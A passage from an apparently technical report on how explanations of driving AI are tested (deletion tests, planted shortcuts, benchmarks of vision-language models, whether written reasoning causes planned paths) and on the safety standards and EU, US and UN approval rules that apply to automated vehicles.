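If a map marks the right pixels, removing them should change the output. In a deletion test, the tester removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and records the network's score after each step. With $x_k$ for the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the result is the average score

$$D=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x_k),$$

and a lower value is better. Suppose the score for "stop" starts at 0.98. With one map, it drops to 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 as the tester removes 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the pixels, for an average of 0.38. With another, it drops only to 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, for an average of 0.81. The first map did better at finding the pixels that matter. An insertion test runs the other way, adding the most important pixels to a blank or blurred image, and there a higher average is better.

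The main objection, as with occlusion, is that the score may fall because the grey holes are unfamiliar and not because of what they hide. The score can also stay high even though the deleted pixels matter, since deleting every red pixel of a stop sign leaves a grey octagon, which still has the shape of a stop sign. Retraining the network on images with holes makes the holes familiar, but the test then measures a different network from the one in the car.

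Editing software now offers a better remedy. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed whole objects from road scenes and filled in a plausible background. They compared three removal programs, and five people rated the results. The best program scored 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. The team still discarded some edits by hand, such as one that removed a vehicle but left the red glow of its tail light.

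### Planting a known reason

In all these tests, nobody knows the true reason for the network's output, so there is no right answer to compare the map with. Testers can solve this problem by training a network whose reason they do know. As in a backdoor attack, they might put a small yellow square on some training images, label every image with a square "stop" and every other image "speed limit", and make sure that the signs themselves don't correlate with the labels. If the trained network then answers "stop" for any image with the square and "speed limit" for any image without it, the square is the reason, and a faithful map has to mark it.

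*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests saliency methods on images that each contain a digit and a shape. One network learns to identify the digit and another learns to identify the shape, so the tester knows which object the saliency map should highlight for each network. The methods it tested, including Guided Backpropagation, highlighted the correct object.

A planted shortcut is usually small, distinct and in one place, but real shortcuts may not be. If a network has learned that dark images usually show motorways, its prediction depends on the brightness of the whole image, which a highlighted patch on a map cannot show. The tester who planted a shortcut also knows where to look, whereas an engineer with an unfamiliar network has to notice an unexpected patch and recognise it as a fault.

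### Same output, different explanation

A stable explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly and the output doesn't. To look for instability, the tester searches for a change $\delta$ that alters the explanation $E$ as much as possible while leaving the answer alone:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} d\big(E(x+\delta),E(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x).$$

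Attacks can manipulate saliency maps. Such an attack resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that it targets the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier teams that manipulated saliency maps this way.

An explanation can be unstable and still be correct. Suppose a brake score is the larger of two numbers, 0.80 for a pedestrian and 0.79 for a cyclist. The gradient attributes the score entirely to the pedestrian. If the numbers change to 0.79 and 0.80, the score is still 0.80, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the cyclist. Both explanations are faithful, because the model itself switches from one number to the other. Stability is also not enough to make an explanation useful, since a blank map is stable and explains nothing. Instability matters most when someone wants to draw a general conclusion from one map, such as that a car brakes for pedestrians,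 or when a manufacturer has a motive to pick the most flattering image.

### Sensible answers about a black image

Written explanations need different tests, because the text can be fluent regardless of what the camera recorded. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on clean road images, 15 kinds of damaged images and completely black images. The team asked 12 models what objects were doing, what would happen next and what the car should do.

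GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the test, kept about 95 per cent of its score on the open-ended questions when the images were black. Another AI model graded those answers and may have rewarded good prose, but multiple-choice questions with one correct answer gave a similar result. On questions about whether an object was turning or going straight, GPT-4o got 59.0 per cent right with the images and 59.5 per cent without. Guessing would give about 33 per cent, and people with clean images got 93.3 per cent.

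The questions gave the models clues. Many named the camera and the object's position in the picture, which is often enough for a good guess. In the source dataset, about 79 per cent of the answers on the car's own movement were "going straight". After the team rebalanced these answers, GPT-4o scored 25.5 per cent with images and 24.0 per cent without, no better than guessing among four options. Some models did depend on the images. Without them, the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent on the questions about objects.

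Small drops on damaged images are therefore poor evidence of robustness. When the team mentioned the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6 points for rain and 13 for darkness, and some models began to answer that they couldn't judge from such an image. This lowered their scores, although in a car it would often be the best answer.

GPT-4o and the other models in that test are now old, and later benchmarks are harder. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes several, including USB, which adds 20 disturbances to unstructured traffic, and ObsDriveBench, which uses real fog, rain and snow. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish what matters in a scene from what is merely visible. For example, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only after stepping out,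 and a parked van doesn't matter. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing.

Four models scored below chance. That may partly reflect the format, because the team counted any answer its software couldn't read as wrong.

### Does the path follow the reason?

A written reason can match the planned path without having caused it, so matching and causation need separate tests. One can test for a match by comparing the text with the path, and for causation by changing the text and checking whether the path changes.

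Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a driving model on about 50,000 scenes. The full version, with images and written reasoning, scored 92.4 in closed-loop simulation. A version with neither, which received only the car's speed, recent movement and route as text, scored 92.5. Without that information, the full version dropped to 79.2. When the team replaced the decision in the written reasoning with a contradictory one from another scene, the score was 92.2.

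These scores also cast doubt on the benchmark, as do the nuScenes scores of planners with blanked cameras. In a second, more direct test, the team mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in the text input, so that a drift to the left became one to the right. In all the outputs they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for the turn, for example to the left, but planned a path in the opposite direction.

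Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on four finished models, without retraining them. They edited each model's own reasoning, for instance by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", and had the model plan again from the same images. Any rewording can shift a path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

$$\Delta=d(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-d(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{original}}),$$

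where $a$ is a planned path and $d$ the average distance between two paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres for blank cameras. The same edit to ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA's path moved more when the team deleted the text than when they changed its meaning.

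In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) took a text that ORION had generated, and that had led it to brake, and inserted it at other moments. This shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, by 0.85 metres. The text clearly affects the path, but seemingly not through its meaning.

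| Model | Stated speed change matches the driving (Nguyen and colleagues) | Stated direction matches the path (Manalu and colleagues) | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 74–100%, depending on the situation | Too few cases | Shuffled words work as well as real sentences |
| AutoVLA | Not tested | 187 of 202 scenes | Deleting the text matters more than changing its meaning |
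| Alpamayo 1.5 | 13–100%, depending on the situation | 71 of 155 scenes | The path responds to the meaning |

An auditor who checked only whether the text matched the path would have preferred ORION and AutoVLA, even though Alpamayo 1.5's path responds most clearly to the meaning of its text. Alpamayo's match scores for speed are low partly because its text still calls for slowing down after the car has almost stopped. Its match score for direction, 46 per cent, is close to chance, but Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on. On a road that bends to the right, a path nudged slightly to the left still ends on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests full turns, and those are much easier to score.

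It is also uncertain how strongly Alpamayo 1.5 depends on its text. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a text about a car ahead on an empty simulated road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. They regard this as an upper limit on the text's effect, because the simulator looks unlike the model's training data, which probably weakened the influence of the images. In the one scene Chembu and colleagues tried, contradictory reasons didn't change the model's path. These tests suggest that the written reason is one of several influences, and that in real scenes it usually has less effect than the camera images.

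Manalu and colleagues also removed the object a model had given as its reason. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning it, so these models' reasons do depend on the picture. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one case the text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed nearly the same.

Like NVIDIA, other developers now train models to make their explanations agree with their driving. *WorkDrive* (2026), a project on roadworks, rewards a model when the curve of its path fits the manoeuvre it declared. This should improve agreement, but a model could also earn the reward by deriving the text and the path separately from the images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore calls for closed-loop tests of whether the reasoning causes the driving.

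### Do explanations help people?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 follow-up to the scrambling tests, Adebayo and other colleagues asked 54 people to judge whether image classifiers, some of them defective, were fit for use. The participants saw saliency maps along with the classifiers' answers, but they failed to identify the defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on whether the answers looked right.

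Short messages to drivers have done better. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015), 64 people drove a simulator with automatic braking. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. The messages were correct by design, so the study shows the value of a true reason but can't show what a false one would do.

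The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested 32 people in a simulator and found that explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust. They found no difference in anxiety or mental workload, though a study of that size can miss a small effect. Higher trust is an improvement only if the car is trustworthy. To measure whether trust is well placed, researchers have to include drives in which the car makes mistakes and check whether people who get explanations step in more often on those drives and less often on the others.

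### Passing for the right reason

The JRC's workshop on vehicle AI proposed using explanations to check whether a car passed a difficult test because it recognised the situation or because of some artefact of the track. In an example from the workshop slides, a dummy pedestrian at the JRC's own site is easier to see when it crosses plain asphalt from one side than when it comes from the other, where grass partly hides its legs. Kriston and colleagues concluded that explanation methods may be suitable only for this check during testing.

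The evidence shows that some explanation methods depend on what a network has learned and can mark a planted shortcut, but they are still far from giving a reliable verdict on a car. Suppose 10 of 100 cars that pass a test do so for the wrong reason. An explanation check flags 8 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 sound cars. Only 8 of the 26 flagged cars then have the fault, so an authority could hardly refuse approval on that basis. The check would still be worth doing, because it narrows the search from 100 cars to 26 and misses only two faulty ones. Before relying on a real method, an authority would need to know its detection and false-alarm rates, which can be measured using planted shortcuts.

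The opposing view is that an authority should test only what the car does. Patrick Seiniger of BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, outlined a way to do this at the same workshop. The rules would set broad requirements and leave the test cases partly to chance, instead of precisely specifying a few tests. This approach was first used for emissions from heavy vehicles. A testing service could choose easy cases, but the authorities that check vehicles already on the market could choose harder ones, so manufacturers would have to build systems that work generally. Seiniger also asked why testers shouldn't randomise tests on the spot.

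On this view, a car that brakes for many different pedestrians in many different places is safe in those places, regardless of why it brakes. If it relies on an artefact, it will fail as soon as a test omits that artefact. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a verbal explanation, and the results for ORION and AutoVLA support this point.

For approval, the behavioural view seems stronger, but random track tests are slow and expensive. By the 3/$n$ rule, 60 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent under those conditions, so the tests could easily miss a shortcut that fails more rarely. An explanation can help testers choose the runs. If the saliency map is bright on the platform that carries the dummy, they can send the platform across the track empty. If the car brakes for it, they have found a fault in the car's behaviour, whether or not the map is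 accurate.

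## What do technical standards ask for?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing a job. Most standards for cars come from ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, whose committees include experts from industry, testing companies and government. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow a standard, unless a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract, as carmakers often do with their suppliers.

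An International Standard needs the broadest agreement of any ISO document. A technical specification or a publicly available specification (PAS) needs less, so it can be published sooner. A technical report only provides information. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, while an annex labelled "informative" contains no requirements.

Manufacturers use standards to build a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. A standard lists analyses, tests and documents that the case should contain. An assessor can check whether any are missing, but the manufacturer still has to show that the results are good enough.

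### Three ways to miss a stop sign

A different standard covers each of three ways a car can miss a stop sign. A memory fault can corrupt the network's parameters. The network may never have learned to recognise signs under snow, so it misses the sign even though every part works as designed. Or someone may have put an adversarial sticker on the sign.

ISO 26262 covers the memory fault because it deals with hazards from malfunctions. Its scope, as given in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, so a fault-free classifier that misreads a fifth of signs in heavy rain falls mostly under another standard. The 2018 edition is still current, and a review confirmed it in 2024, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). National bodies began a 12-week vote on drafts for the next edition on 14 October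 2026.

The snow-covered sign falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, first published in 2022. The standard deals with "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or components that perform too poorly. Uber's software in Tempe fits this description, since it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions by design. The standard covers emergency braking and Levels 1 to 5, including foreseeable misuse such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes cybersecurity threats. A second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

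ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing the risk of attack throughout a system's life, from concept to decommissioning. In a threat analysis, engineers list what an attacker could damage and how, and rate how feasible each attack would be. Feasibility is hard to rate for an adversarial sticker because real incidents are scarce. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the next edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The main changes listed there include more examples of threat analysis but nothing specific to AI.

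Safety and security are harder to separate on the road, because a vandal's blank sticker and an attacker's printed pattern may expose much the same weakness. The two teams responsible for them need to see each other's test results.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI life cycle

In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much a system's behaviour depends on data and in covering the system's whole life. A month later, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and addresses both gaps.

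The specification applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, whether the AI performs a function or safeguards one. It has a wider scope than ISO 21448 and includes, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that the specification is relevant when AI contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. A program that only recommends music would not be covered. According to ISO, the document focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

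Most cars need several of these standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of AI that estimates a battery's state of charge. It applies PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 to the complete function and its ordinary software. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A sign-recognition system has a camera, so its developers would need ISO 21448 too.

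*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the AI life cycle in PAS 8800 as an extension of the V-model of ISO 26262. The life cycle starts only after the vehicle team has analysed the hazards and given the AI team its safety requirements. If the vehicle team never considered people pushing bicycles across a road, the AI team may receive no requirement about them.

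Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of the specification's "shall" requirements.

| Stage | What the developers must do |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error |
| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology, and assess differences between the development computer and the one in the car |
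| Data | Plan each dataset from collection to maintenance, analyse which gaps could cause unsafe errors, and trace data requirements to safety requirements |
| Verification | Test components alone and after integration, with pass/fail criteria for every component test |
| Validation | Confirm that the safety requirements hold once the AI is part of the larger vehicle system |

The developers must also report any safety requirement that the AI meets only for some inputs. The vehicle team can then add another sensor or restrict the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a component that fails only in thick fog may be acceptable in a car that is designed not to drive in it.

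All this work supports an assurance argument, which divides the claim that the AI is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. ISO provides for both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. A measured accuracy of 95 per cent supports a claim about how the AI performs on the road only if someone also argues that the test images represent conditions there.

The safety argument has to stay valid after the car is sold. Developers plan how to collect data from the field, evaluate new risks and re-examine the argument periodically. The specification groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment. In Hawkins's example, training starts from a network that had worked in an autonomous truck. This saves training time, but the truck's safety evidence doesn't carry over to the new car.

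### Robustness and explainability in PAS 8800

PAS 8800 treats robustness and explainability as possible sources of safety requirements. According to Ansys, which sells engineering simulation software, developers consider such properties and decide which apply to the component. A team could therefore omit an explainability requirement if it can defend that decision. Robustness is harder to omit because the tests must adequately verify the safety requirements across the specified range of inputs, including darkness and rain if they are in that range.

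Verification must also provide confidence that the AI has no unintended functionality, and explanation methods could help. For example, a saliency map might help to show that a sign classifier is responding to junctions. The final draft from August 2024 listed saliency maps in an informative annex, along with robust learning, confidence calibration and ways to handle out-of-distribution data, and ISO kept the annex in the published version. Developers can choose among these methods or use others.

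PAS 8800 sets no general numerical threshold for robustness or explainability. According to its introduction, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. PAS 8800 includes guidance on designing metrics and thresholds, but each project has to choose and justify its own.

Language models have exposed further gaps in the standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a language model whose slow response could delay steering, and finds the solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. PAS 8800 also has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a model does what people intend.

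The specification is becoming a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The committee first considered splitting it into new publicly available specifications, but in March it dropped the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can add detail on particular methods, such as machine learning. Both projects are at an early stage, so the 2024 document is the one manufacturers can use for now.

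### Standards for automated driving

An automated driving system needs a safety case for the whole vehicle as well as for its AI. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 and 4 systems. One annex applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO published ISO/TS 5083 in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December.

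The American standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is organised around the safety case. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it isn't meant for an ADAS whose driver must watch the road. It gives designers lists of prompts for topics their argument should address. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and expects design teams to add their own items. The third and latest edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks.

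*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complementary, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient on their own for Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation.

### General standards for AI

Other standards cover AI in any industry. A carmaker can borrow their methods, but has to work out how they apply to a car.

| Document | Subject | Published as |
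|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Technical report, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing that robustness | International Standard, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Aims and methods of explainability | Technical specification, 2025 |
| DIN SPEC 92001 | Quality of AI over its life cycle, with separate parts on robustness and explainability | German specification in three parts, 2019 to 2023 |
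| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | Technical report, 2024 |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the standard most closely related to the proofs that programs such as alpha-beta-CROWN produce. It can help an engineer choose and apply a formal method, but the engineer still has to decide which changes to a traffic sign matter.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the last document in the table, sorts AI technologies partly by how well existing safety standards fit them. For Class I technologies, a standard such as ISO 26262 is enough. PAS 8800 adapts the report's ideas on simulation, physical tests and redundant designs to cars, but doesn't use its classes. ISO and IEC have since begun work on TS 22440, a follow-up series that contains requirements.

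### From a hazard to a test: pedestrians at night

Hawkins shows how a safety case connects a risk on the road to a test of a stop-sign detector. The vehicle team first limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It then uses that limit, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. The AI team combines this requirement with limits on false and misplaced detections to set a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. The detector must reach that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with up to half the sign hidden.

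The same chain can be built for pedestrians at night. Suppose an ADS drives at up to 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) on unlit roads. If it needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet surface, its stopping distance is

$$13.9\times 0.5+\frac{13.9^2}{2\times 5}\approx 26\text{ metres}.$$

With a small margin, the software has to confirm that a pedestrian is there by the time the car is 30 metres away. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

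| Link | Entry in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a pedestrian on an unlit road because it detects the person too late |
| Vehicle requirement | Confirm pedestrians by 30 metres, missing at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Property | Robustness to darkness, with the clothing and weather found in the ODD |
| Metric | Share of pedestrians confirmed by 30 metres |
| Threshold | At least 99 per cent for the camera and 99 per cent for the lidar, if their misses are independent |
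| Evidence | Night recordings, track tests, and tests of both sensors on the same pedestrians |
| Monitoring | Records of late detections in cars on the road |

The metric counts pedestrians rather than frames because a per-frame score can hide people the detector never finds. Suppose the camera takes ten frames as the car approaches the 30-metre point, and the software confirms a pedestrian after five detections. If the detector misses 5 per cent of frames at random, the chance that the software fails to confirm a pedestrian is about 3 in a million. Another detector might find everyone in every frame except people in black coats, whom it never finds. If they make up one pedestrian in twenty, this detector also scores 95 per cent by frame, but the software never confirms those pedestrians. Hawkins's requirement for stop signs has the same weakness if the misses cluster on particular signs.

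The threshold depends on the car's design. By the 3/$n$ rule, a direct test of the 1-in-10,000 limit would take about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. If a camera and a lidar each miss at most 1 person in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person at most once in 10,000. Testing each sensor to that level takes only about 300 pedestrians. But the misses may not be independent, because a black coat that is hard for the camera to see may also reflect little of the lidar's light. If the lidar misses half of the people the camera misses, the combined miss rate rises to 1 in 200. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the misses are independent, as well as evidence for each sensor's miss rate.

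Evidence for every condition is hard to collect. Hawkins asks for data on each viable combination of six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign. Three of the features have four levels and three have three, which gives 1,728 possible combinations. If all of them were viable, the dataset's roughly 52,000 images of 43 types of sign would provide, on average, less than one image of each type per combination. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. Synthetic images alone would be weak evidence for pedestrians at night, because the simulated brightness changes in the ACDC comparison predicted performance in real darkness poorly.

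Test results can also lead the team to revise earlier decisions about how the car operates. Hawkins's chosen detector met the 0.90 threshold up to a haze level of 0.5, and one of the suggested responses is to allow the car to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Likewise, if the pedestrian detector worked only up to 20 metres in the dark, the car could drive more slowly at night. At 40 km/h, its stopping distance would be about 18 metres, just within the detector's range.

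### How good is good enough?

Critics object that the standards prescribe a process without stating how good the result must be. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise says that PAS 8800 addresses the link between AI metrics and vehicle safety with process guidelines. A carmaker can complete and document the process well and still set a poor threshold. Two carmakers can both follow PAS 8800 even if one allows its detector to miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the other allows 1 in 1,000.

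The reply is that no single threshold would suit every use. Accuracy of 90 per cent may be acceptable for an assistant that only displays signs, as the ZF and BSI team assumed in its audit, but far too low for an ADS that decides when to stop. The pedestrian example supports this, because the camera's threshold depended on the speed, the brakes and the second sensor.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, the highest risk level, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can estimate chip failure rates in broadly the same way for every car, but a pedestrian detector's accuracy depends on which pedestrians are in the test set. A useful threshold for AI would therefore also have to specify the test population.

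This is a good argument against setting one accuracy figure for all AI, but a weaker argument against setting figures for common functions. For example, a standard could set the largest share of pedestrians that a car driving itself at 50 km/h on an unlit road may miss, and define how to sample those pedestrians. Each manufacturer could still decide how to divide detection between camera and lidar.

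## What must be shown before a vehicle may be sold, and why is certification hard?

A carmaker with a finished safety case for an automated driving system (ADS) must still meet legal requirements before selling the vehicle. In the European Union, a public authority decides before the sale whether the evidence is good enough, while in the United States the manufacturer decides and the regulator can intervene later. Both systems developed around parts such as brakes and lamps, which engineers can specify fully and test directly.

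### Type approval and self-certification

For European type approval, a manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state. The authority, or a testing company acting as its technical service, examines the documents and tests sample vehicles. The approval then covers every vehicle of that type, and other member states recognise it.

An American manufacturer certifies its own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA, the US regulator, can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and seek recalls. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers and suppliers, notes that US law requires these standards to be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can tell whether its vehicle complies. Such a standard can be written for stopping distance, but not yet for driving in general. The Alliance quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data,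 methods and metrics for performance standards for automated driving systems (ADS) "do not yet exist". NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of how 81 existing standards apply to unconventional vehicles, particularly those with an ADS.

Self-certification gets new technology onto the road sooner and makes clear who is responsible for it, but a weakness in an AI component may be discovered only after it has endangered people. Type approval provides an independent check before sale, though that check is only as good as the authority's tests.

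China also requires government approval before sale, and its mandatory national standards are legally binding. Its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's automated driving regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

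Driver assistance systems follow separate rules. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems leaves responsibility with the driver, who must watch the road and the system at all times. The rest of this section is mainly about ADS, which operate without a driver supervising them in this way.

### What EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that its overall risk is no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

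| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Normal, critical and failure scenarios derived from the operational design domain (ODD) | Checks that they cover the ODD reasonably well |
| Safety concept | Hazard analyses, design measures and validation results | Makes spot checks and tests specific points |
| Safety management system | Evidence of working processes for design, suppliers, monitoring and updates | Audits them and issues a certificate for up to three years |
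| Tests | A vehicle and its declared limits | Conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on the road |
| Simulation | Evidence that simulated results match physical ones | Accepts simulation only alongside physical tests |
| In-service reporting | Reports of safety-relevant occurrences | Can check whether the approval is still justified |

Some of the scenarios come with exact limits. If another vehicle cuts in, the ADS has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

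$$\text{TTC}=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference, $\beta$ the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), $\rho$ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds the braking takes to build up. For a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres.

The formula also indirectly limits the time available for perception. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A camera recording 10 frames a second therefore provides about seven frames in which to recognise the vehicle, and then one more before braking must begin.

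The regulation's limits apply in all environmental conditions. No car can brake at 6 m/s² on ice, so a manufacturer would have to exclude ice from the ODD or justify different values, which the regulation allows.

So far, manufacturers have been able to sell such vehicles in the EU only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this cap, starting with valet parking. The regulation limits the parking function to 30 km/h and requires it to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path.

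Several tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines circularly as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect. The manufacturer specifies this object, so a system that can't detect toddlers could be tested with a larger dummy. The authority sets the pass criteria and can add scenarios, so it should require a child-sized dummy wherever children may be present.

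### Where AI appears in the EU regulation

As Régnier and colleagues observed, none of the regulation's performance requirements refers to an AI component, but some of the provisions on assessing compliance come close to doing so. Manufacturers must demonstrate "adequate robustness" of the perception systems against sensor malfunctions and bad weather. They must also document how the system processes data if it uses algorithms that keep learning. The European Commission doesn't define how much robustness is adequate, and the regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, although a separate UN regulation covers cybersecurity.

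Another provision effectively requires explainability, because the manufacturer must list all inputs and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. For a modular system, this could mean explaining that a shorter distance to an obstacle leads to harder braking. For an end-to-end model whose inputs are millions of pixel values, the manufacturer cannot describe the effect of each one, and a general statement such as "the camera affects steering" gives the authority no useful information.

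Similarly, the regulation does not require assessors to have expertise in machine learning. They must be competent in functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality, and be able to link these to cybersecurity. An assessor could therefore be fully qualified without knowing how to tell whether a network withstood an attack because the network is robust or because the attack was weak.

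### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China.

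Both rely on a safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance threshold. Manufacturers instead provide four kinds of evidence:

- an audited safety management system for the ADS's whole life
- results from simulation, track tests and real traffic
- a documented safety case
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicle goes on sale.

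UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

The rules will take effect at different times in different places. Under the procedure in a UN (2026) notice of 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, and it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation has no equivalent date. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the regulation, and that a country that can't do so tells the UN why. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary ADS guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and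 safety management, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

The lawyer Gardner notes in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) that the UN rules are technology-neutral. NHTSA's outline of the draft global text has no separate group of provisions for AI, robustness or explainability. The draft does seem to have included a statement on AI, because the suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA submitted a clarification of one in December 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). Such a statement is not necessarily a requirement.

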